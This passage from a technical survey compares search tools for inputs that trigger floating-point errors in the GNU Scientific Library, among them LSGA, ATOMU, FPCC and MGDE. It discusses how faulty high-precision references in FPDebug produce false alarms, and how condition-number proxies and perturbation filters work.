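Zou and colleagues tested LSGA on 154 functions from GSL 1.16, all of which take and return only double-precision numbers. Of these, 104 have one input and the rest have two to four. They compared LSGA with a random search, which draws every bit at random, and with a standard genetic algorithm, which treats numbers as strings of bits and evolves a population of 20 over ten generations. Each method ran FPDebug 200 times per function, which took about a minute.

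| Search | Found the largest error | Error over 10 times LSGA's | Error under a tenth of LSGA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSGA | 105 functions | – | – |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 24 | 5 | 44 |
| Random search | 11 | 3 | 55 |

The remaining 14 functions were ties. LSGA was clearly the best of the three, although its error was within a factor of ten of random search's on 96 functions.

The standard algorithm's weakness probably comes from how it changes the exponent. It flips each bit with 10% probability, so it alters at least one of the 11 exponent bits about two times in three. Flipping the highest of these bits changes the exponent by 1,024. The algorithm therefore tends to jump away from a promising exponent, whereas LSGA takes small steps around it.

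Random search did well where large errors were common. One example is the spherical Bessel function bessel_j1, on which random search reached a relative error of 109. GSL computes this function from a series when |x| is below 0.25, and otherwise as (sin(x)/x − cos(x))/x. About half of all doubles fall in the second case, and when Zou and colleagues drew 100 random inputs from that half, 15 gave a relative error above 1. So about 7.5% of all random inputs give an error that large, and 200 draws are practically certain to include one.

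They attributed these errors to cancellation in the subtraction, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. If the sine and cosine were correct to 16 digits, a relative error above 1 would require the two terms to agree in nearly all of those digits, which is very rare for random inputs. GSL calls its own sine and cosine routines here. Zou, Zeng and colleagues later used ATOMU to find relative errors of 2.9 × 10⁹ in the sine routine and 8,000 in the cosine routine, at inputs above 10¹⁷. Either these routines gave wrong values before the subtraction, or the reference value was wrong.

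### The comparison with BGRT

Zou and colleagues also ran LSGA and BGRT on six small textbook programs. The table shows the largest relative error each method found on each program. Only the first two are numerically stable.

| Program | LSGA | BGRT |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Inv | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Root | 8.1 × 10⁷⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Poly | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
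| Exp | 1.0 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Cos | 0.92 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

LSGA separated the stable programs from the unstable ones, and BGRT did not. Zou and colleagues suggest that BGRT cannot exploit the higher errors around the worst exponents. BGRT's starting ranges may matter just as much, but Zou and colleagues do not state them. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Global Search for Inputs Triggering High Floating-Point Inaccuracies*, later ran BGRT on three polynomials. Its average largest error was above 10¹⁸ ULPs on all three with inputs between −170 and 170, but only about 3 ULPs with inputs between −1.7 × 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹⁰. BGRT needs many correct halvings in a row to get from a very wide range down to ordinary numbers, whereas LSGA starts with many of its inputs there.

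### Eighteen suspected bugs

LSGA found relative errors above 0.1% in 59 of the 154 functions. A large error isn't always a bug, because some are hard to avoid and the developers may know about them. Many GSL functions return an estimate of their absolute error along with the result, and Zou and colleagues used these estimates to identify unexpected errors. They counted a function as a potential problem if its relative error was above 0.1% and its absolute error was more than ten times GSL's estimate.

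LSGA found 18 such functions, the standard genetic algorithm found seven, and random search found five. For the gamma function, GSL estimated an absolute error of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but FPDebug measured 0.1. For the Riemann zeta function, the relative error was 9.58 × 10¹³. Zou and colleagues reported the 18 functions to GSL's developers but had received no reply when they published.

There are probably fewer than 18 separate faults, because the list contains three pairs with identical relative errors: zeta and the closely related eta function, two versions of an Airy function's derivative, and two versions of a Bessel function.

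Zou and colleagues knew that code written for one precision can make the reference value inaccurate, but they expected such code to be rare.

### Operations that work in only one precision

In *Detecting and Fixing Precision-Specific Operations for Measuring Floating-Point Errors* (2016), Wang, Zou and colleagues examined 48 mathematical functions in the GNU C Library and found precision-specific operations in 25 of them. Several of the researchers had also worked on LSGA.

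The typical example is a trick for rounding a number x to the nearest integer:

(x + n) − n, with n = 6755399441055744 = 1.5 × 2⁵²

In real arithmetic this is x. In double precision, neighbouring numbers between 2⁵² and 2⁵³ are exactly 1 apart, so the processor rounds x + n to an integer. Subtracting n then leaves x rounded to an integer. The factor 1.5 puts n in the middle of that range, so the trick also works for negative x.

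By default, FPDebug computes its higher-precision values with 120 binary digits. At that precision, numbers as large as x + n are less than 10⁻²⁰ apart, so the sum keeps the fractional part of x, and subtracting n gives back x almost unchanged. FPDebug uses this as the correct result and therefore reports the intended rounding as an error.

*Empirical Research and Automatic Processing Method of Precision-specific Operation* (Wang and He, 2018) traces this through the library's exponential function. For x = 0.45, the function first multiplies x by log₂ e, which gives 0.649. It then uses the trick to find the nearest integer, which is 1, but the high-precision run gets 0.649. The measured relative error was around 10⁻¹⁷ until the subtraction, where it jumped to 0.54.

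The fault affects the result. For exp(−0.0277), ordinary double precision gives 0.972680127073140, which is correct to all 15 digits. With every operation in higher precision, the function returns 0.972681569708922, which is wrong from the sixth digit on.

Wang and colleagues found two other patterns. One splits a number into two shorter parts by multiplying it by 2²⁷ + 1, a constant that suits only the 53 binary digits of a double. The other changes the stored bits directly. The logarithm function, for example, overwrites the sign and exponent bits to bring a number into the range from 2 to 4. FPDebug does not recognize this as a floating-point operation, so its high-precision copy of the number keeps the old value. Wang and colleagues identified 48 distinct operations, of which 44 were rounding tricks.

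To measure the effect, they recomputed 21 of the functions with a separate calculator that guarantees its accuracy. The table gives the average relative error for five of these functions in double precision, in higher precision throughout, and in higher precision with the precision-specific operations left in double.

| Function | Double precision | Higher precision | Higher precision, repaired |
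|---|---|---|---|
| exp | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| sin | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.043 | 7.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| log | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10.9 | 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| tan | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| acos | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The last row shows that such an operation can be harmless. For the other four functions, the supposed reference was far less accurate than the result it was meant to check. Wang and He found that in 11 of 19 functions, raising the precision gave a worse answer on more than 70% of the inputs, and for exp it did so on all of them.

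A search like LSGA favours inputs with a large measured error, so it will favour inputs on which the reference is badly wrong just as it would favour those with real errors. Any program that calls the C library's functions can also be affected by the fault when it runs in FPDebug.

Wang and colleagues' repair runs most of the program in higher precision and switches back to double for the precision-specific operations. They find these operations automatically by looking for ones that magnify the measured error enormously on at least 70% of the inputs. Ordinary cancellation rarely affects that many inputs, because it requires two nearly equal operands. They also exclude operations whose results are usually close to zero, since many accurate algorithms deliberately use such operations to compute a tiny correction term.

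With a magnification threshold of 10⁶, the method found all 48 known operations, plus 16 false positives. With a threshold of 10¹⁰, it found 41, plus 7 false positives. Missed operations and false positives can both make the reference values inaccurate. At an intermediate threshold, one false positive made the repaired power function less accurate than plain double precision on 1,379 of 1,681 inputs.

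### Rechecking the suspected bugs

Wang and colleagues reran some of LSGA's error-triggering inputs with the repair and confirmed three false alarms. For the function exprel_2, the relative error was 2.85 before the repair and 5.25 × 10⁻¹² after it. For two synchrotron functions, it fell from about 0.5% and 0.4% to below 10⁻¹².

Yi and colleagues then checked all 18 functions on the inputs LSGA had reported. Their reference was mpmath, a Python library that computes mathematical functions to any chosen precision with its own code. They concluded that 16 of the 18 were false alarms. In three of those 16, the error was still between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, far above normal rounding error but below the 0.1% threshold.

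One of the two remaining cases is doubtful. Yi and colleagues give a relative error of 7.33 × 10⁴⁹ for the function hyperg_0F1, but Zou and colleagues had given the same figure as its absolute error, so it may be a copying mistake. The other case, the Clausen function, had a relative error of 3.7% according to mpmath and 5.5% according to FPDebug.

ATOMU, which searches using condition numbers, gives another comparison for nine of the functions. Zou, Zeng and colleagues used mpmath to check the inputs ATOMU found. All figures in the table are relative errors.

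| GSL function | LSGA, FPDebug reference | LSGA's input, mpmath reference | ATOMU's input, mpmath reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeta | 9.58 × 10¹³ | 2.04 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.29 × 10⁻² |
| eta | 9.58 × 10¹³ | 2.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.53 × 10⁻² |
| zetam1 (zeta minus 1) | 1.42 × 10⁻² | 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.26 × 10⁻³ |
| airy_Ai_deriv | 1.54 × 10⁶ | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.70 × 10⁻³ |
| airy_Ai_deriv_scaled | 1.54 × 10⁶ | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.09 × 10⁻² |
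| clausen | 5.52 × 10⁻² | 3.74 × 10⁻² | 0.936 |
| exprel_2 | 2.85 | 5.25 × 10⁻¹² | 5.51 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| synchrotron_2 | 3.67 × 10⁻³ | 1.30 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.16 × 10⁻¹³ |
| gamma | 1.07 × 10⁻² | 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For the last three functions, neither check found a large error, so LSGA's figures were most likely artefacts of FPDebug. For gamma, LSGA's figure is about 500 billion times ATOMU's.

The first six functions do have errors above 0.1%, but LSGA had found only the Clausen function's. ATOMU's input for zeta is −9.999999999999984, nine floating-point numbers away from −10, where the function is zero. A search with random significands has practically no chance of hitting such an input. LSGA's report that zeta can be very inaccurate was correct, but apparently by coincidence. It overstated the error by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, and a developer who debugged the function on LSGA's input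 would have found nothing to fix.

The ATOMU figures alone would not prove that FPDebug was at fault, because Zou, Zeng and colleagues tested GSL 2.5, whose code may differ from version 1.16's, and ATOMU and LSGA used different inputs. Yi and colleagues' figures are stronger evidence because they come from the same inputs as LSGA's. For exprel_2, the repaired FPDebug and mpmath also agree to three digits.

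### What remains of LSGA's results

The false errors also affected the study on which LSGA's design is based. Yi and colleagues remeasured the error of erf for inputs between −8 and 8. They found errors of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with FPDebug, but none as large as 10⁻¹⁵ with mpmath. The peak that Zou and colleagues had seen near exponent 1023 was therefore probably an artefact. The C library's exponential function is wrong by about one part in a million, which is enough to cause the peak if erf calls that function.

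The finding that so many significands give large errors may have a similar explanation. A precision-specific operation gives a false error on most inputs that reach it, whereas cancellation near a zero causes real errors on only a few inputs. Testing random significands is therefore a good way to find faults in the reference, but it is likely to miss many of the real errors.

Some evidence still supports starting the search near the middle of the exponent range. For each of 42 functions, Zou, Zeng and colleagues list one input that triggers an error above 0.1%, checked with mpmath. Of these inputs, 27 have magnitudes between 0.3 and 170, and the other 15 have magnitudes above 10¹¹ or below 10⁻⁴⁰. Yi and colleagues also cite bug reports about GSL functions that become inaccurate for all inputs beyond about 823,550, which does not fit the idea that large errors are confined to a narrow band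 of inputs.

All three searches used FPDebug, so LSGA's win on 105 of 154 functions shows only that it was the best at raising the error FPDebug reported. Nobody has established how much of that lead would remain with a sound reference. Zou and colleagues published spreadsheets with the largest error each method found, but Yi and colleagues could not rerun LSGA because the tool itself was not public.

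### Errors that the reference hides

A reference value can also be wrong in the same way as the program, and then a real error goes unnoticed. This is a particular risk with double-double arithmetic, a form of higher precision that stores each number as a double plus a second double for the part that rounding removed. It slows a program down by a factor of only about 10.

Panchekha, in *Absorption in Double-Double Arithmetic*, works through √(x + 1) − √x for x = 10¹⁰⁰. The exact answer is about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹. The program returns 0, a relative error of 100%. The double-double calculation goes like this:

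| Step | Stored value | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 |
| √(x + 1) | 10⁵⁰ | −6.834625285603891 × 10³³ |
| √x | 10⁵⁰ | −6.834625285603891 × 10³³ |
| √(x + 1) − √x | 0 | 0 |

The first residual correctly records the 1 that the addition lost, which should make the two square roots differ by 5 × 10⁻⁵¹. But rounding the square root to a double causes a much larger error, nearly 7 × 10³³, and the residual has to hold both. Doubles of that size are about 10¹⁸ apart, so the tiny difference disappears. The two residuals are then identical and cancel, so the reference value is 0, the same as the program's result. Panchekha calls this absorption.

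FPDebug's 120 bits would not have helped here, since 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 takes 333 bits to represent exactly. Herbie avoids this problem by raising the precision until the answer stops changing. For double-double arithmetic, Panchekha suggests passing on only one source of error at each step instead of adding them all up. If √(x + 1) passes on the error from the addition and √x passes on none, the final residual is the correct 5 × 10⁻⁵¹. How a tool should choose which error to pass on is still an open question.

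Using more digits doesn't help if the program's method is inexact. Zou, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sine routine that uses the first four terms of a series for small x. In higher precision the routine still uses four terms, so the reference leaves out the same remainder. In their example the remainder is too small to matter in double precision, but if a programmer stopped the series too early, the comparison would not reveal the mistake. The same is true of code that repeats an approximation a fixed number of times. FPDebug also makes its high-precision run follow every branch the original program takes, so it can miss cases where the program takes the wrong branch.

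Hidden errors are harder to discover afterwards than false alarms, because the search drops any input whose measured error is zero, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Yi and colleagues could recheck LSGA's 18 functions because the inputs were on record.

A separate implementation such as mpmath avoids most of these problems, but it exists only for functions with a known mathematical definition. Zou, Zeng and colleagues studied 107 one-variable GSL functions and could check 88 of them this way, though they had to write some of the reference versions themselves. They also checked some surprising results by hand. For a scaled exponential integral at x = −2.7 × 10²²⁸, GSL returned 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and mpmath returned −3.7 × 10⁻²²⁹, a relative error of 3 × 10²¹². This error was real, because the function is very close to 1/x for inputs this large, and 1/x agrees with the mpmath result.

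## ATOMU, FPCC and MGDE: search guided by condition numbers

BGRT and LSGA need a reference value for every input they try, which makes them slow, and a faulty reference can misdirect the search. ATOMU, the tool of Zou, Zeng and colleagues, searches without reference values. It looks for inputs that give some operation in the program a very large condition number, and the user checks the actual error afterwards. The condition number is a proxy objective, a quantity that the search maximizes in place of the true error because it is faster to compute. However, most of the inputs ATOMU reports are harmless. Two later tools, FPCC and MGDE, are designed to avoid these false alarms in different ways.

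### From single operations to the final error

Each operation multiplies the relative error of its operand by a condition number and adds a small rounding error of its own. Zou and colleagues apply this rule repeatedly, from the first operation to the last, and get a formula for the whole program:

error of the result = Σ (rounding error of an operation × Σ (product of the condition numbers along a path from that operation to the result))

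The outer sum runs over all operations and the inner one over all paths. An intermediate value that the program uses twice reaches the result by at least two paths, and each path contributes to the error.

In the earlier example of (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 10⁻⁷, almost all the error comes from one path, which carries the cosine's rounding error through the subtraction and the division.

The formula gives an upper estimate because it uses the absolute values of the condition numbers, while errors from different paths can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

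The table lists the condition numbers of the main operations, without their signs, and the operands that make them large.

| Operation | Condition number | Dangerous operands |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | x/(x + y) and y/(x + y) | x close to −y |
| x − y | x/(x − y) and y/(x − y) | x close to y |
| sin x | x · cot x | near multiples of π other than 0 |
| cos x | x · tan x | near odd multiples of π/2 |
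| tan x | x/(sin x · cos x) | near multiples of π/2 other than 0 |
| arcsin x | x/(√(1 − x²) · arcsin x) | near 1 and −1 |
| log x | 1/log x | near 1 |
| exp x | x | large x, but overflow limits x to about 709 |
| x to the power y | y and y · log x | x near 0, or large y |
| x · y and x / y | 1 | none |
| √x | ½ | none |

ATOMU evaluates these formulas in ordinary double precision while the program runs. It treats each call to a library function such as exp as a single operation, so the rounding tricks inside the C library, which had misled FPDebug, do not affect it. If ATOMU analyzed the library's internal operations, the trick (x + n) − n would appear extremely dangerous, with a condition number of about 7 × 10¹⁵ for x near 1.

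### How ATOMU searches

ATOMU runs a separate search for each operation that can have a large condition number:

1. Draw 100,000 random inputs from the whole range of doubles. Run the program on each and record the condition number of every operation. All the searches share these inputs.
2. For the operation under study, rank the inputs by condition number and pick one at random, with higher ranks more likely. In an example with ten inputs, the first has a 22.4% chance, the second 17.9% and the last 3%.
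3. Change the chosen input by a normally distributed random amount. The typical change is 1% of the input at first and shrinks steadily to 10⁻¹³ of it.
4. Run the program on the new input, record the condition number and add the input to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 new inputs. If the largest condition number is above 10, report the input that produced it.

The changes shrink as the search proceeds, so it explores widely at first and then closes in on a peak. By the end, a typical change moves the input by only a few hundred floating-point numbers, which lets ATOMU reach the narrow error peaks around a function's zeros. The 88 GSL functions in the main experiment have about 40 potentially dangerous operations each, so with these settings ATOMU can run a function about 500,000 times, compared with 200 times for LSGA.

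The search produces an average of 11.8 inputs per function, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may not cause large errors. If a reference such as mpmath is available, checking them all takes about 0.09 seconds per function. Otherwise, a developer has to examine them by hand. ATOMU therefore ranks first the inputs with the fewest floating-point operations between the dangerous operation and the end of the program, because an error that arises late has fewer chances to shrink. Among the 42 functions in which ATOMU found a significant error, the top-ranked input revealed it in 31 (74%), and one of the top four did in 95%. With the inputs in random order, the figures were 21% and 57%.

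### Results and the comparison with DEMC

ATOMU found relative errors above 0.1% in 42 of the 88 functions. In the other 46, the largest error was 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so no function fell near the threshold. Zou and colleagues reran five of those 46 with a thousand times as many inputs and found errors of the same magnitude.

The ATOMU paper compares ATOMU with DEMC, the search component of the repair tool AutoRNP. Yi and Chen (2019), in *Efficient Automated Repair of High Floating-Point Errors in Numerical Libraries*, report that AutoRNP repaired 19 of 20 GSL functions. DEMC divides the domain into parts, searches them coarsely, and then searches the promising places more finely, using high-precision results as a guide. It combines two standard methods, differential evolution and Markov chain Monte Carlo. Differential evolution keeps a population of inputs and makes new ones by adding the difference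 between two members to a third. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes random steps that usually, but not always, lead to higher values.

| | ATOMU | DEMC |
|---|---|---|
| Significant errors in 49 shared functions | 28 | 20 |
| Average time per function | 0.34 s | 585.8 s |
| Average size of the significant errors | 54.2 bits | 57.5 bits |

ATOMU found errors in all 20 of DEMC's functions and in eight more. It searched the full range of doubles, while DEMC searched only a given range, such as −168 to 100 for the eta function. The errors DEMC found were somewhat larger on average, plausibly because it maximizes the error itself. ATOMU stops at the input with the largest condition number, where the rounding error may be small.

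### The condition number of the whole function

One of the eight functions is GSL's lngamma, which computes log|Γ(x)|, the logarithm of the gamma function. For negative x it uses the formula

log|Γ(x)| = log π − (log|sin πz| + log Γ(z)), with z = 1 − x

At x = −2.457024738220797, the program gets 1.1447298858493964 for the expression in brackets, and log π is 1.1447298858494002. The first number has a relative error of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the two numbers are so close that the subtraction leaves 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The exact answer is about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the relative error is 30.6%.

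DEMC follows an estimate of the whole function's condition number, and it probably missed this error because it never came close enough to ATOMU's input to detect the peak there. The function crosses zero about eight floating-point numbers away from that input. Near such a crossing, the condition number is roughly |x| divided by the distance to the zero, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the input but only about 250 at a distance of 0.01, so a coarse search or a plot could easily miss the peak. Zou and colleagues' explanation, that the estimate is close to zero around this input, therefore cannot be entirely right.

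The program for (1 − cos x)/x² is a better example. Near zero, the subtraction has a very large condition number but the function as a whole has a very small one, so a search guided by the whole function's condition number would move away from the inputs on which the program fails.

The difference also matters for repair. *OFP-Repair* (2025) starts from errors found by ATOMU and uses the whole function's condition number to identify those that a programmer can fix without higher precision. If that number is small but the program's error is large, the formula is at fault and a better one can remove the error. For many of the errors in GSL, though, the function's condition number is itself large. ATOMU's inputs for the Bessel function J₀ and the Legendre polynomial P₂, for example, lie right next to zeros of those functions, where the relative error is large mainly because the exact answer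 is tiny. In lngamma the absolute error is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which would be harmless to a caller that adds the result to a number of ordinary size.

### How often a large condition number is a false alarm

In *FPCC*, Yi, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran ATOMU 100 times on the same 88 functions and checked every reported input with mpmath. For the 42 functions with significant errors, ATOMU reported an average of 723 inputs, of which only 141 caused an output error above 0.1%. For the other 46 functions, it reported 303 inputs, none of which caused an error that large.

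This is compatible with the ATOMU paper's claim that the tool has neither false positives nor false negatives, because that claim is about functions, after mpmath has checked the inputs. Zou and colleagues counted a function as faulty only if mpmath confirmed an error on at least one input, so a function with one genuine error and 25 false alarms counts as a correct detection. They confirmed 13 of the 42 functions by further analysis. The two papers largely agree where they measure the same thing. Yi and colleagues found that ATOMU's top-ranked input caused a significant error 73% of the time, compared with 74% in the original paper.

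Most of the false alarms are unsurprising given the reporting threshold. A condition number of 10 turns a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ into one of 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible. But even an extremely large condition number can be harmless if a later operation hides the error. Yi and colleagues illustrate this with the program

fabs(1 − 3/x²) + 1

where fabs is the absolute value. ATOMU reports x = 1.732050807568877, which is just below √3.

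| Step | Computed value | Relative error | Condition number | Chain condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x · x | 2.9999999999999987 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 2 |
| a = 3/(x · x) | 1.0000000000000004 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − a | −4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.19 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| b = fabs(1 − a) | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.19 | 1 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| b + 1 | 1.0000000000000004 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for b, 1 for the constant | 5 |

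The subtraction produces a tiny number with a relative error of 19%. After the program adds 1, the relative error is less than one part in 10¹⁶. ATOMU reports the input because of the condition number of 2.3 × 10¹⁵, although the answer is as accurate as double precision allows.

The same thing happens in real code. In GSL's Airy function, the input that ATOMU ranked most suspicious, about −0.077, leads to a subtraction with a relative error of 35%. The next operation adds 0.375 and reduces the relative error to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. When Yi and colleagues replaced that addition with a multiplication, the 35% error carried through to the result.

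### Chain conditions

FPCC replaces the condition number of a single operation with a running total, the chain condition, which is the last column of the table. For an operation with operands u and v, the rule is

chain condition of the result = (chain condition of u × condition number for u) + (chain condition of v × condition number for v)

A constant or an input to the program has a chain condition of 1. An operation with one operand has only the first term.

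In the example, the constant 1 contributes 2.25 × 10¹⁵ to the subtraction and a contributes three times as much, for a total of 9.0 × 10¹⁵. In the final addition, b has a condition number of only 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so it contributes 4. The constant adds 1, which brings the chain condition to 5. This is small, so the program as a whole barely magnifies rounding errors.

The rule is closely related to the path formula behind ATOMU. The difference is that FPCC uses the total at the end of the program as its objective, whereas ATOMU maximizes one factor at a time. FPCC therefore needs only one search per program:

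1. Divide the input range into intervals, with one for each power of two between 2⁻²² and 2⁸⁸ and wider ones elsewhere.
2. In each interval, use a standard method called direct search to find an input with a large chain condition.
3. From the best ten of these inputs, continue with a line search, which follows the chain condition uphill.
4. Report every input whose chain condition is above 10¹⁴.

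The line search takes advantage of the proxy's smoothness. The true error jumps irregularly from one floating-point number to the next, but in the functions that Yi and colleagues plotted, the chain condition rose steadily towards the inputs with the largest errors.

| | FPCC | ATOMU |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a significant error | 42 | 42 |
| Inputs reported for those functions | 1,053 | 723 |
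| Inputs that caused a significant error | 1,049 | 141 |
| Inputs reported for the other 46 functions | 0 | 303 |
| Average time on the 42 functions | 0.14 s | 0.30 s |

FPCC's four false alarms all had errors above 0.01%, just short of the error threshold. Still, the chain condition itself does not explain all of the difference between 99.6% and 19.5%, because FPCC reports an input only when the condition number is above 10¹⁴, while ATOMU reports one above 10. Nobody tested ATOMU with a higher threshold. Yi and colleagues also chose 10¹⁴ by experience. They calculated that an error of 0.1% corresponds to a condition number of about 5 × 10¹², and multiplied that by 20.

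FPCC's inputs are also repetitive. Three related functions, the sine, the cosine and sin(x)/x, account for 332 of them. When Yi and colleagues traced the errors to the source code, they found 43 faulty places in the 42 functions, and the inputs from either tool were enough to reveal all 43. A developer who uses FPCC gets far fewer misleading reports but learns of no additional faults.

The 43 places fall into four groups:

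- Twenty are ordinary cancellations. GSL computes the Legendre polynomial P₃ as 0.5x(5x² − 3). At x = 0.7745966692414834, 5x² rounds to exactly 3 and the program returns 0, a relative error of 100%. A fused multiply-add, which computes 5x · x − 3 with a single rounding, avoids this.
- Twelve come from the routine that reduces a large angle to the range from 0 to π/4. It stores π/4 to about 75 bits, which is enough only for inputs up to about 823,550. This explains the old bug reports about inputs beyond that value, as well as the huge errors that ATOMU found in GSL's sine and cosine.
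- Six come from computing sin(πx) with a rounded value of π. For x = 100 the program gets 1.96 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 0, so a test for whether the sine is zero fails.
- Five are calls to a function such as the logarithm with a rounded operand in its danger zone.

### MGDE: solving for the dangerous input

Tan, Zheng and colleagues argue that ATOMU and FPCC still depend too much on starting near the right input. Their tool, MGDE, solves an equation instead. Subtraction is dangerous when its result is close to zero, so MGDE can set the result equal to zero and solve for x. For operations whose result goes to infinity where the operation is dangerous, such as the hyperbolic sine, MGDE sets the reciprocal of the result to zero.

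It solves these equations with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies

new x = x − g(x)/g′(x)

where g(x) is the quantity that should become zero. Geometrically, each step follows the tangent to the point where it crosses zero. MGDE treats the program as a black box, so it estimates the derivative from two nearby values, as (g(x + h) − g(x − h))/2h.

Take the program sin(x) − 0.4, which Tan and colleagues use as an example. The subtraction is dangerous near x = 0.41151684607. Starting from x = 1, Newton's method gives:

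| Step | x | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.18292 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.40472 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.411507 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.41151684605 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The next step reaches the limit of double precision. Once x is close to the zero, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, whereas BGRT gains one binary digit per halving. The error peak near a zero is narrow and hard to find by sampling, but these steps can reach it because g itself is smooth and crosses zero at an ordinary slope.

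Newton's method does not converge from every starting point, so MGDE divides the doubles into 32 intervals and starts from one random point in each, taking at most 20 steps per attempt. In a test on the derivative of the Airy function, Tan and colleagues used 2,000 evenly spaced starting points between −100 and 100, and 953 of them led to an error-triggering input.

### Filtering by perturbation

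Like ATOMU, MGDE targets individual operations, so it also finds inputs whose errors disappear later in the program. It filters these out with PI-detector, which makes small changes to the results of operations with large condition numbers and compares the program's final output with the original. If the output hardly changes, MGDE discards the input. In fabs(1 − 3/x²) + 1, for example, when 3/x² is close to 1, a small change to it would greatly alter the result of the subtraction but have almost no effect on the final sum.

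Several of the same researchers had built an earlier tool, *DELA*, on this principle (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). DELA changes the result of every operation by one ULP and measures the effect on the output. Sometimes the changes cancel. If both operands of a subtraction become one ULP smaller, the difference stays the same and DELA misses the error. This happened for two inputs, and the researchers solved it by changing the results of successive operations by one, two and three ULPs in turn.

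DELA detected 48 of 51 known errors and took 0.13% of the time that mpmath needed. On a much larger program, it took about one hour for 1,000 systems of 3,000 linear equations, while 128-bit arithmetic took nearly 74 hours. Both methods ranked the same three systems as the least accurate.

The DELA paper attributes the three missed errors to a difference between GSL and mpmath, not to a fault in GSL. One of them is in the Lambert W function, which solves w · eʷ = x, at x = −6.15 × 10⁻⁴². For such a small x, the solution equals x to all available digits, and mpmath returns x. GSL's answer is off by more than 40%, so the error is real. It probably occurs because an iteration stops too early. Changing intermediate results by one ULP simulates rounding errors, so it may not reveal an error with a different cause.

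### When the input is exact

Perturbation can also raise false alarms. The DELA paper presents GSL's Legendre function Q₀, computed as 0.5 · log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), as a case where the high-precision reference hides an error. Near x = 1, the subtraction has a very large condition number and DELA measures a large error, but GSL and mpmath agree to every printed digit because the result is correct. The input x is a double with no rounding error, and the subtraction 1 − x is exact, so the condition number has no error to magnify. *OFP-Repair* makes the same point about ATOMU, that cancellation between two exactly represented numbers causes no error.

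FPCC's rule has this weakness too, because it gives every input a chain condition of 1, as if the input had already been rounded. For GSL's logarithm, the chain condition is 1/|log x|, which exceeds 10¹⁴ when x is within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, even though GSL computes the logarithm accurately there. FPCC reported no inputs for this function, presumably because its search never came that close to 1.

Newton's method does come that close. MGDE lists significant errors in the logarithm, the logarithm of |x| and the spherical Bessel function j₀. ATOMU's largest errors in these three functions were below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and FPCC reported nothing for them. Tan and colleagues checked their inputs with mpmath, but one of their examples suggests that the check may be at fault. They give a relative error of 2.28 × 10⁻³ for the sine of 3.14159265358979, although the C library's sine is accurate to within two ULPs.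 The nearest double to that decimal number differs from it by 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing this difference by the exact sine, 3.24 × 10⁻¹⁵, gives 2.28 × 10⁻³. The measured error therefore comes from converting the decimal number to a double, not from the sine routine. If the same conversion error occurred in the main experiment, it could account for the results for all three functions.

### Comparing the number of bugs

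Tan and colleagues report that MGDE found 89 bugs in 44 of the 88 functions, whereas FPCC found 48 bugs in 29. MGDE was also faster, taking 0.013 seconds per function compared with FPCC's 0.085. Over 100 runs, it found between 83 and 96 bugs per run, and 71 bugs appeared in every run. Of the inputs left after MGDE's perturbation filter, 97.8% caused a significant error according to mpmath.

FPCC's own paper reports 42 functions, not 29. The difference is probably mainly because Tan and colleagues dropped every input for which GSL estimates a relative error of at least 10⁻⁶, reasoning that the library already warns the caller. They applied this rule to both tools. It left 380 of FPCC's inputs, compared with 1,053 in the original study, and none of the 80 that FPCC had found for the sine. Many of FPCC's largest errors occur at very large inputs, where GSL's estimate is likely to be high. But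 FPCC also did badly on some ordinary inputs. For the derivative of the Airy function, it tried about 2,860 inputs between −100 and 100 without finding a valid one, and running it for about 100 times as long did not help.

The bug counts depend on how a bug is defined. Tan and colleagues count an operation as a bug if its condition number is above 10⁵ and a small change to its result alters the output by more than 10⁻¹⁰. Two operations that contribute to the same inaccurate result can therefore count as two bugs, and the required output change is far below the 0.1% threshold for a significant error. Yi and colleagues traced errors to lines of code and counted 43 in nearly the same functions, so MGDE's count of 89 does not show that it found twice as many faults. The comparison with FPCC's 48 is more informative because both counts use the same definition and MGDE found every bug that FPCC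 did.

### Programs with several inputs

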